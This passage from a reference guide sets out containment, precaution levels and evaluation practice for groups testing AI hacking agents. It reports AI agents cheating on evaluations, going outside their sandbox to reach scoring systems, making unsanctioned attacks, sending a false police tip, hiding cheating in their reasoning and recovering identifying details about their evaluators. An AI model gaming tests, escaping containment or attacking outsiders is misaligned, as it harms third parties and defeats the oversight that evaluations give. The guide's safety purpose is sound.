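ARTEMIS has no comparable score. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that ARTEMIS compared well with human professionals on a large organisation's live network. However, the study was too small for firm statistical conclusions and did not test how much each part of the scaffold contributed.

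The table can't be read as a ranking, because the models and tasks differ. *AWE* (2026) reports that its scaffold solved 51.9% of XBOW and MAPTA solved 76.9%, but MAPTA ran on a much more capable model, so the gap doesn't show which scaffold is better. AWE also cost about a third as much to run. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its private hard tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that year. Irregular credits better models, training data and scaffolds, without separating their effects.

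None of these comparisons include ARTEX, which came out only in late July 2026. Groups that want to include it will have to run it themselves, on isolated machines, given what happened at WorkOS.

### A procedure for measuring the lead

The choice of public scaffold can matter as much as anything the group has built. With GPT-5, Codex averaged 67% on XBOW, while the other two coding assistants Dhakal and colleagues tested, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 53% and 50%. MAPTA leads Codex by less than 10 points, but would lead by 27 if Pi were the baseline. A group that picks a weak baseline can easily convince itself that it has built something dangerous. It can also underestimate its own scaffold by testing it carelessly or on tasks that are too easy.

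1. **Fix the model.** Use the same version and settings for every scaffold. Test the project's own model and, if possible, the strongest open-weight model, because a scaffold may help one more than the other.
2. **Choose several public scaffolds.** Include a general coding assistant and at least two specialised tools. Start with their default instructions, since both sets of security instructions that Dhakal and colleagues wrote for Codex lowered its score. Then spend the allowance for cheap improvements on the most promising one.
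3. **Keep the test tasks separate.** Develop and tune every scaffold on one set of tasks, freeze the code, and only then run it on another. The test set needs some long tasks, preferably private ones. Give each challenge a new random flag for each run, so that a model can't repeat one from its training data.
4. **Equalise the budget.** Set the same limit on spending or tokens, and allow the same number of attempts. A time limit alone is not enough. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave every scaffold the same time per challenge, but the Claude Code version spent $5,122 and the Codex version $1,713 to solve the same number.
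5. **Repeat each task at least five times.** Codex solved 70 challenges in each of its two runs with GPT-5, but only 59 were the same ones.
6. **Check how the agent succeeded.** Count a success only if the flag is correct, because 8 of the 13 scaffolds in Peng and colleagues' test reported a false one at least once. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) uses two models from different companies to examine the records of each run, which reduces the bias of any one judge.
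7. **Calculate the difference with an interval.** Report the result for a single attempt and for several.

Wei and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping. A computer draws at random from the recorded attempts at each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 5,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives an interval. They keep the list of tasks fixed, so their interval covers only chance variation between runs. A group that wants to know how its scaffold would do on other tasks should also draw the tasks at random, using the same tasks for both scaffolds in each round and recording the difference between their scores.

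These intervals can be wide. If the 104 tasks are a random sample and each scaffold runs once, a rough interval for MAPTA's 9.6-point lead over Codex goes from 2.5 points behind to almost 22 ahead. Comparing the scaffolds task by task would probably narrow it, but a group that finds a lead of this size on a hundred tasks can't be confident that its scaffold is ahead.

The group should also record the cost per solved task, because a scaffold that solves no extra tasks may still make attacks cheaper. Codex with GPT-5 solved 77.9% of XBOW in at least one of two runs, slightly more than MAPTA's published score, so an attacker who can try twice may not need the specialised scaffold. But those two runs cost $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single run.

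### Converting the lead into months

A lead in percentage points doesn't show how long it will take others to catch up. If every task has an estimated human completion time, the group can fit AISI's curve to the results for each scaffold and compare the two time horizons. The lead in months is then

lead = *D* × log₂(*R*),

where *D* is the number of months in which the horizon of the best models doubles, and *R* is the horizon with the group's scaffold divided by the horizon with the public one.

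In a hypothetical example, a group runs a frontier model with the best public scaffold and finds an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. With its own scaffold, the horizon is 60 minutes, so *R* is 2. AISI's doubling time is 4.7 months, so someone with the public scaffold would need to wait about that long for a frontier model that could do the same work. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind frontier models, so the capability would be freely available, without provider safeguards, after roughly 9 to 12 months. If the group had instead used the best open-weight model, that wait would be only about 4.7 months, because there would be no lag to add.

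The uncertainty in *R* makes the time estimates uncertain too. If the interval for *R* runs from 1.3 to 3.1, the lead is between 2 and 8 months, and the capability becomes freely available after 6 to 15 months.

Faster progress shortens the lead:

| Horizon doubles every | Lead from doubling the task length | Freely available after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 8 months | 12 to 15 months |
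| 4.7 months (its estimate of February 2026) | 4.7 months | 9 to 12 months |
| 2.35 months (hypothetical) | 2.4 months | 6 to 9 months |

With a shorter lead, others will catch up sooner and the group's measurement will go out of date sooner, but the agent is no less capable today.

The conversion assumes steady progress, but model capabilities improve in jumps. A release like Mythos Preview could erase a lead of several months in a day, and six months without a major release could extend one. The formula also leaves out improvements to public scaffolds, which would bring the date forward. Attackers who bypass the safeguards on a closed model would also bring it forward, because they don't have to wait for an open-weight one. The wait could be longer for particular skills, such as attacking browsers, where Kimi K3 was far behind.

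Sometimes there is no meaningful ratio to convert. If the public scaffold solves none of the tasks and the group's scaffold solves a few, the group can't use the trend to estimate when others will catch up. If both solve nearly everything, the tasks are too easy to measure either horizon. AISI's trend is also a poor fit for a scaffold built for one kind of target, because it averages over many skills. In these cases the group should record the raw results and costs, and treat the length of its lead as unknown.

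## Setting levels of precaution and the triggers for raising them

Capability scores and scaffold leads improve security only if a research group has decided beforehand how to respond to them. It can do this by setting precaution levels, each a fixed set of isolation, monitoring and publication rules that applies once stated conditions are met. The large AI developers already do something similar, but they wrote many of their rules for model releases, so a research group that borrows the method needs its own conditions.

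### The developers' thresholds

Developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or assess the model further. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024. According to the 2025 version, twelve companies have published safety policies.

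The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) why developers settled on capability. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, but more of it doesn't always make a model more dangerous. The likelihood and severity of harm would be a more direct measure, but they are very hard to estimate. Capability is a compromise between these two measures.

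Most of the members' cyber thresholds describe a model that can either help a person with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack or conduct a whole attack by itself. The table paraphrases six thresholds the Forum lists, as they stood in January 2026.

| Developer and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Makes attacks easier to scale up, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
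| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automates the takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice |
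| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person real help, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |

Only some of these thresholds suit a group that is worried about its own agent. OpenAI's and Meta's fit better because they cover attacks that the model carries out itself. Google DeepMind's and Amazon's concern the help that an attacker gets from a model, and no attacker is involved when an agent strays from its test. Amazon's is still useful because it counts only help beyond what is already public, and the scaffold lead is the same comparison applied to software.

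OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It first treated a launch as High on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution in the model's system card. Less than seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

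The wording of the thresholds leaves a lot to judgement. In the December 2025 post, OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The definition in the Frontier Model Forum's list refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so a model might meet one description and not the other. The Forum accepts that companies have no agreed meaning for "significant" help or for state-of-the-art security. It also says nobody yet knows which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends using several kinds of evidence.

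A small group, unlike a large company, can't convene a committee for each model, so it needs conditions that it can check without one, such as whether its agent has finished a particular cyber range.

### Rules for work inside the laboratory

The safeguards in the Forum's report mainly address people who misuse a model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests or filtering its output. They give little protection when a group has permission to switch them off. They also don't cover every risk that exists before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that a model can already do harm at that stage through internal misuse, theft or its own actions. As worded, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds don't distinguish between a model in the laboratory and one on sale, so they don't settle which safeguards an internal test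 should have.

OpenAI's rules now explicitly cover laboratory work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (when employees use a model for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It believes the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI listed controls on outgoing connections among its protections in December 2025, but restructured its research systems only after the attack on Hugging Face.

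AISI similarly argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially since risks now emerge during development. The paper sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent, as advice that could later inform formal standards. AISI had just changed its own testing, for example. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and resumed most evaluation work about the end of September, once it had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests.

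NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence, published more detailed advice four days after AISI's October post. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers training and evaluating what the US government calls "super intelligence" agents. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, with a strict list of permitted connections where possible. They also tell organisations to design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

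Two of their recommendations are especially useful for setting levels. Organisations should decide in advance how to score the severity of incidents and apply criteria to near-misses too, meaning events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies also call for a risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that one assessment can cover several runs. This makes the work manageable for a small group, which can assess a project once and reassess it only when something changes.

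### Whether any standard binds an outside group

By late 2026, no AI safety standard appeared to bind a research group that only runs other people's models. The US practices are voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA nevertheless said they were meant particularly for unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which many testing groups run. AISI is not a regulator and says it does not want to impose requirements. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment.

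Existing rules elsewhere, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, apply to companies that develop models. New rules may do the same. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a proposal by the advocacy group ARI, would create binding US standards for only a handful of well-resourced frontier developers.

The US practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A group whose agent damages a company may then have to explain in court why it didn't follow them. Ordinary laws against unauthorised access and the group's contract with its model provider apply in any case.

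### Levels for a small group

The table below is this reference's own illustration. No study has tested its cut-offs, and a group should adjust them to its own work.

Each project gets two levels of precaution. Its capability determines the containment level, which sets the rules for isolation and monitoring, and its scaffold's lead over public tools determines the publication level. A project can therefore be at level 4 for containment and level 1 for publication.

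| Level | Capability with safeguards off | Scaffold lead | Isolation | Monitoring | Publication | Event that moves the project up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No attempt gets past the first machine on a range | Under 3 months | Disposable virtual machine, with outbound access only to listed addresses | Keep full records and read a sample every week | Code and results | The agent reaches a second machine, or the lead reaches 3 months |
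| 2 | An attempt reaches other machines, but none finishes the range | 3 to 6 months | As level 1, with all outbound traffic passing through a monitored gateway | Automatic alerts, and a person on call who can stop the run | Results at once, code after 3 months and a new measurement | One attempt finishes a range, or the lead reaches 6 months |
| 3 | An attempt finishes a range with weak defences | 6 to 12 months, or unknown | No outbound access, and new machines for each run | Live monitoring that can stop the run, and a person on call | Results and a general description, but no code until the lead falls below 6 months | One attempt finishes a range with strong defences, or the lead reaches 12 months |
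| 4 | An attempt finishes a range with strong defences, or the agent passes every test the group can find | 12 months or more | As level 3, on separate hardware, after someone outside the project has tested the barrier | As level 3, with a person watching throughout | Results only, after outside review | None higher: any action outside the task stops the project until an outside review |

The capability column uses the best attempt because one successful run is enough to do harm. An agent that finds a previously unknown flaw in real software belongs at level 3 or above, whatever its range results, because the next flaw it finds could be in its own sandbox. A group with no range results for its model, whether its own or published, should also start at level 3. Even level 1 excludes open internet access, because a weak agent can still bother strangers, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent a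 false tip to the police.

For the scaffold lead, the group should use the upper end of its interval. In the earlier example of a scaffold that doubled the length of task an agent could complete, the interval ran from 2 to 8 months, so publication would be at level 3. If the group finds this too strict for a best estimate of 4.7 months, it can narrow the interval by testing on more tasks. A scaffold the group downloaded and left unchanged has no lead, so it needs no measurement. The risk from theft depends on both capability and lead, so the group should protect its code, notes and model credentials at the higher of its two levels.

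Some events should raise the level before anyone has new test results:

- **The system becomes stronger.** If the group changes to an untested model or checkpoint, removes safeguards or exceeds the tested token budget, containment goes up one level until the tests are complete. It goes up further if published results already justify that. The group should run the tests themselves at the higher level.
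- **The agent has a near-miss or acts outside its task.** This counts even in a simulation. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, a tendency that a test of ability would not measure.
- **The measurement of the lead is more than three months old.** Public scaffolds and open-weight models may have changed even if the project hasn't. The group should treat its lead as unknown until it measures again.

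A project should move to a higher level of precaution automatically when it meets a trigger. Moving to a lower level should require a full set of tests and the agreement of someone who doesn't work on the project, because its members have an interest in fewer rules.

### The levels in two projects

Suppose some students use Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, the old open-weight model in Wei and colleagues' experiment, with the same public scaffold. They add the loop that rewrites the agent's instructions after each failure and run the agent on practice challenges. In its best attempt on a small range, the agent breaks into the first machine and then gets stuck.

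The project is at level 1 for containment, so the students need a disposable virtual machine, a short list of permitted addresses and perhaps an hour a week to read records. It is also at level 1 for publication, and they can publish everything, because anyone could add the same loop for a few dollars.

Now suppose the students replace Qwen with Kimi K3. That model has finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so containment rises straight to level 3, even though the students haven't written any new code. They have to remove outbound access and set up live monitoring before the first run. If they can't, they should keep Qwen.

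In the other project, a team tests GPT-6 Astra, with its classifiers off, on a range with strong defences. The team uses a downloaded, unmodified scaffold. Astra's published results on Zero Energy already put the project at level 4, so the team needn't test the model first. The project needs separate hardware, an outsider to test the barrier and a person watching every run. Judging by what AISI paid for such runs, the staff may well cost more than running the model.

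For publication, however, this team is at level 1. It can release its scaffold settings and scores immediately because the scaffold is already public. It should still check its run records for unpatched flaws in real software, which need separate handling no matter how far a team's scaffold is ahead of public ones.

### Measurements that come too late

The strongest objection to setting precautions by capability is that a group often won't know how capable its agent is. On the capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI cites, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. A group that reviewed its precautions twice a year could have run the second model under rules meant for the first.

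Raising the level for every untested model deals with this delay, and is a modest version of OpenAI's decision to plan as though each new model could reach High. It doesn't help when the test result is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A group can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by counting published results and near-misses as well as its own scores.

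Developers can also be slow to recognise that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The label wasn't necessarily late, since one attack doesn't show that a model can break into many well-protected systems. But a group that waited for the label would have tightened its isolation too late.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A small group has an easier choice because it can reverse its own rules within days. An unnecessary week at level 3 only loses it some time, whereas staying at level 1 a week too long may let its agent get into someone's customer records.

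### A public baseline that keeps rising

The publication rule is weak in a different way, because it limits how much each release adds to public tools but not the total. Suppose four groups publish scaffolds in turn, each building on the last and just under three months ahead of the public tools available at the time. Each release would be at level 1, but together they would put public tools almost a year ahead of where they would otherwise have been. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, agents using public scaffolds could then handle tasks nearly six times as long.

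The real effect would probably be smaller, because others would have made some of the same improvements anyway. But the problem applies to any rule that compares a project with what is public, including Chauvin's advice not to push too far ahead and Amazon's threshold. As public tools improve, a more dangerous release can pass the same test.

To keep itself from splitting one large release into several small ones, a group can add up the leads of everything it has released in the past twelve months and apply the publication rule to the total. It can't correct for other groups' releases on its own. That would take a shared limit, which none of the voluntary practices described above provides. The rising baseline does not loosen the table's containment requirements, because the isolation and monitoring rules depend only on what the agent can do.

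### Maximum isolation for every frontier run

One could avoid most of these judgements by giving every frontier model the strictest isolation available, whatever its test scores. OpenAI comes close to this position when it says frontier training should have no live internet access. NIST, NSA and CISA also give it some support, because a group that expects its agents to find mistakes in its controls has good reason not to rely on fine distinctions between agents.

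A uniform rule is attractive because nobody has to notice when a precaution becomes necessary. AISI allowed open internet access based on an outdated judgement of what precautions were proportionate to the risk. If it had followed a rule against such access for frontier models, its agents would not have had the connection they used to act against outsiders.

The burden would be heaviest for small groups. AISI needed several of its own teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to strengthen its security, and some of the work was still unfinished when it resumed testing. Three researchers at a university could not do the same. Some small groups would turn to less secure ways of working with open-weight models, and others would give up. Fewer outsiders could then check developers' claims about their models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee already counts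 the lack of independent verification among the UK's gaps.

Complete isolation would also hamper defensive work. It would rule out the ARTEMIS study and WorkOS's own tests with ARTEX, since both involve live systems. Even on a simulated network, AISI gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker has.

RAND, a policy research organisation, lists proportionality among the principles that help security rules gain legitimacy and adoption. This is a practical reason to set different levels of precaution, since groups are more likely to follow rules they have the resources to follow. But it is a weak reason to relax isolation around the strongest models, because a mistake with them can harm people who never agreed to take part in the research.

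With safeguards off, the two approaches lead to nearly the same rules. A current frontier model will usually be at level 3 or 4 in the table, and neither level allows outbound access. The remaining disagreement is mainly about defensive tests on live systems, which a group can allow as written exceptions. The owner of each system should consent, the agent should be able to reach only the listed systems, and a person should watch the whole run. The exception should expire when the test ends or the model changes, so that it doesn't stay in force without review.

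## Deciding what the agent is given

A group can lower a project's risk before the agent runs, when it chooses the model and target, decides which tools and information the agent will have, and writes the task. These choices limit the damage if isolation fails, and some also make the agent less likely to act outside its task.

### Access to the model

Ordinary access to a commercial model needs no application, and it is enough for an agent that only reviews source code, fixes known flaws or sorts security alerts. If the agent attacks practice machines, the model may refuse, which spoils the measurement. The model's safeguards offer some protection against accidents, but they have gaps. In *End to end hacking with language models* (2024), Chauvin foresaw that each step of an attack could look innocent while the whole sequence did not, so a filter may need to read the entire session. Zhuo,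 Ding and colleagues criticize filters that judge single messages for the same reason in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026).

Researchers who need fewer refusals can apply for vetted access. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would soon offer defenders tiered access to its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic now both have such programmes. The programmes also give access to models that ordinary customers can't use, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber. The table gives the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, at about the start of December 2026. API keys are the passwords software uses to connect to a model.

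| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days, no long-lived keys from 15 December |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Background checks, organisation-controlled devices, controls on outbound connections |
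| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | As Red Team Access, plus malware protection and a review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, sorting vulnerabilities, testing patches | GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
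| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, vulnerability research | Separate approval, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI.

A small research group may qualify only for the lower tiers. Anthropic accepts universities as organisations, but it designed Red Team Access for testing firms and for red teams, whose job is to attack systems to find weaknesses. An in-house red team has to document its organisation's security programme, name its own lead, and show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Three academics who build agents might meet these requirements with their university's security certificate and their own papers, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* terms in October,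 Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Vetted access leaves some safeguards in place. OpenAI says that Daybreak does not remove every refusal, and Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to block searches for weak points in live production systems. A score under vetted access may therefore understate what the model can do. A team can also test the wrong configuration, because Daybreak's reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them, and in the Codex app each user must also switch them on.

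Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse. This gives the group an outside check on its runs. But it also means that another organisation holds records that may describe unpatched flaws in other people's software.

Switching the safeguards off gives the best measurement of what a model can do. AISI can get them removed as a trusted testing partner, but neither company's public terms offer this. With the safeguards off, containment depends on the other barriers. Anthropic describes testing without cyber safeguards as standard, and its models were running that way in all four of the incidents it reviewed, when a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. The safeguards might not have stopped the agents, but they would have been one more obstacle. A group with permission to remove them can leave them on while it debugs the scaffold,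 the network and the scoring, and turn them off only for the runs that measure the model.

Researchers can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval. Zhuo and colleagues point out that once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer update the safeguards or control who uses it. That is bad for security in general but convenient for research. A group that runs the model on its own machines can keep the same version for a whole study, and it holds no privileged key to a restricted model that thieves could steal. But no provider monitors for misuse or can cut the agent off. An open-weight model is often enough for studying scaffolds, though a group that wants to know what the newest closed models can do has to test those.

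### Targets and permission

Practice systems, such as capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges, are the safest targets because an agent that stays inside one harms nobody. They also simplify real systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

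A group can get closer to real conditions by installing real software on its own machines. The software may have flaws that nobody has found, but no customers depend on the copy. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to attack local systems like these to predict how criminals will behave. The attacking agents would stay inside audited ranges, and researchers would use the findings to build agents that can only defend. A copy still lacks a real deployment's settings, data and staff, all of which can matter in a break-in.

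A test on a live system includes them, but a mistake can interrupt a service or expose personal records. Such tests make the most sense when the owner wants to learn about its own defences. A group that only wants to measure its agent can usually learn enough from a copy.

Testing a live system without permission can be a crime. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorisation, and obtain information. Neither offence requires damage. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

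Both offences depend on what a person knew or intended, so it is less clear how they apply when an agent strays by accident. The group could still face a civil claim, and it would be hard to argue that the accident was unforeseeable if its agents had strayed before. An agent on the open internet can also reach computers in several countries with different laws. A group therefore needs legal advice if it plans live tests, and has another reason to block outbound access if it doesn't.

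Approval from a model provider does not replace permission from the system's owner. OpenAI says Daybreak doesn't authorise anything outside systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its standard approval covers an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work, in which researchers report flaws under the software owner's published rules. Client work needs a separate application.

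The owner's written permission should list the systems, dates and methods, and name a person who can stop the test. If the systems run on a hosting company's machines, the group should check whether it needs that company's consent too. The agent's instructions should include the same limits. They won't contain the agent, but adding them takes almost no effort. AISI had not specifically told the agents in its July incident to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

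### What the agent can learn about its surroundings

Keeping the scaffold's code from the agent is now a sensible default. Chauvin did this before he thought it necessary. An agent that can read the code may find weaknesses in its own controls, or a key that someone left there. Staff names and details of the group's other systems also need to be kept from the agent, though this is difficult.

*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published by AISI in April 2026, describes a test in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the sandbox had no outside connections except to language models. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out the full name of the employee operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI strengthened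 the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

This result shows that hiding details is unreliable when the agent can still reach them, though not how often an agent would investigate its surroundings unprompted, since AISI had asked for the search. It is better to leave such details out from the start. The group can use account and machine names that identify neither the organisation nor its staff, and keep the project's machines separate from other research. A program outside the sandbox can add the real key to approved requests, so the agent never holds it. If the agent needs a credential, the group can create one that expires when the run ends and gives access only to what the run requires.

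These details matter because many tests let agents use outside services. AISI points out that an agent could include sensitive information in its requests to such a service, either through its own reasoning or because of hostile instructions it has read. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anonymity is less useful against this problem, and AISI notes that an unusually empty environment can itself reveal the test.

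Wrong information can also be dangerous. In the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the agent's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the agent was online. An agent that believes such instructions could reasonably mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise. Before every run, someone should check such statements with a simple connection test from inside the sandbox.

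### Splitting abilities between agents

Differential scaffolding, Chauvin's proposal to split capabilities between agents, limits what any one agent can do. One agent might look for flaws in source code without access to a running system to attack. Another might write an exploit, given a description of a known flaw and an isolated copy of the affected software.

The results of such a split are hard to combine. Suppose the first agent finds 40% of the flaws in a test set, and the second can exploit 50% of them when someone describes the flaws to it. An agent with both abilities might complete between 0% and 40% of the attacks, depending on whether the flaws that are easy to find are also easy to exploit. The split also leaves out whatever an agent learns in one stage and uses in the next.

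It is unclear whether any group has adopted the proposal as a safety rule. Scaffolds such as Cochise divide work between agents, but they do so to improve performance, and the agents together keep every ability. Zhuo and colleagues would separate attacking agents from defensive ones, but the attacking agents would still have every ability needed for an attack. Anthropic applies a similar idea to people in the advice on its access tiers. It advises organisations with more than one tier to keep each in a separate workspace, role or cloud account, and to give the highest tier only to the few staff whose work the lower tiers block.

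Stronger general models have weakened the proposal. Chauvin could have kept his agent off most websites just by withholding a browser. But newer models can write their own scripts when they lack a tool, as Peng and colleagues saw, so removing a tool no longer reliably removes the ability. A group can still withhold things that a model can't write for itself, such as a network route to the target or a working password.

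A split also fails if the agents can communicate. In AISI's July incident, one agent left public instructions that agents in later runs found and used. Separate agents therefore need separate storage and accounts, and a person should review whatever passes between them.

For a group that studies a single skill, such as finding flaws in source code, splitting has few drawbacks and is worth doing. A group that measures complete attacks has to give one agent everything and rely on containment.

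### Tasks that invite cheating

A badly designed task can push an agent towards the behaviour the group most wants to avoid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut to the agent's goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. AISI found attempts to cheat in all its cyber evaluations and by every model it checked, although it had not prompted any of them to do so.

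GPT-5.4 cheated most often and the two Anthropic models least, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's rates are minimum figures, because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and it thinks developers' training methods have a large influence. A group therefore can't assume that a model will follow the rules because it is less capable, or because it is more capable.

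**Unsolvable tasks.** In one AISI case, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it went outside AISI's systems to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. It set off a security alert but did no damage. The missing safeguard was a check that the task could be solved. In some runs of the July incident, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so fixing the task solves only part of the problem.

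AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. A small group can do this with a script that solves the task from the agent's starting position. It can run the script before each batch, since a software update may break a task. Ranges without a planned solution, such as Zero Energy, are harder to check. The group should expect some runs on them to have no chance of success and isolate the agent accordingly.

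It can also help to let the agent stop and report that it believes the task is impossible. The scorer should record this separately from an ordinary failure. Some agents may give up too early, so the group should first try the option on tasks it knows are solvable.

**Findable answers.** One common form of cheating in AISI's tests was searching the internet for solutions. Private tasks and new flags for each run make such searches less useful. The models AISI tested also probed the evaluation software for solutions, so the group should keep the answers and the scoring program on machines that the agent cannot reach. Blocking web searches makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can look things up, but local copies of manuals and standard tools restore some of that realism.

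A scorer that checks only whether the flag is correct rewards an agent as much for stealing the flag as for solving the challenge. The scorer can instead check for evidence of the intended steps, such as a record that the agent took control of the target machine. Any action outside the scope should invalidate the run, even if the agent also found a legitimate solution.

Automatic checks won't catch every cheat. AISI manually reviews the records behind all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results include a successful cheat. This review takes time, so a small group might have to read only the successful runs and a sample of the rest. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because the models in AISI's tests did not reliably admit to it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often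 didn't mention it.

Careful scoring matters even more if the group trains its agent on successful runs, as Wei and colleagues did, because a run that succeeded by cheating would become an example for the agent to copy. The group should remove such runs before training.

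## Isolating the agent from outside systems

If an agent goes outside its task, the sandbox has to keep it away from other people's systems. Most sandboxes have several layers, so an agent that gets through one still faces the next. In the worst incidents of 2026, the weak layer was the network boundary, which controls what the agent's machine can contact.

### The layers of a sandbox

An agent attacking a practice machine might try to open a researcher's private file. The first layer that could stop it is the process, a running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory and checks its permissions whenever it tries to open a file or a connection. If the agent's commands run under an account without access to the file, the operating system blocks the attempt. This works only if the permissions are set correctly and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces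 them without error.

A container gives a set of processes its own view of the machine, with separate files and network settings, so the agent can't see the researcher's files. Containers start quickly and use little memory, so a group can run thousands at once. But they share the host machine's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel may let an agent escape from any of them.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent can take over the virtual machine's whole operating system without affecting the host. Isolation depends on the hypervisor and on everything that links the virtual machine to the host, such as shared folders and the simulated network card.

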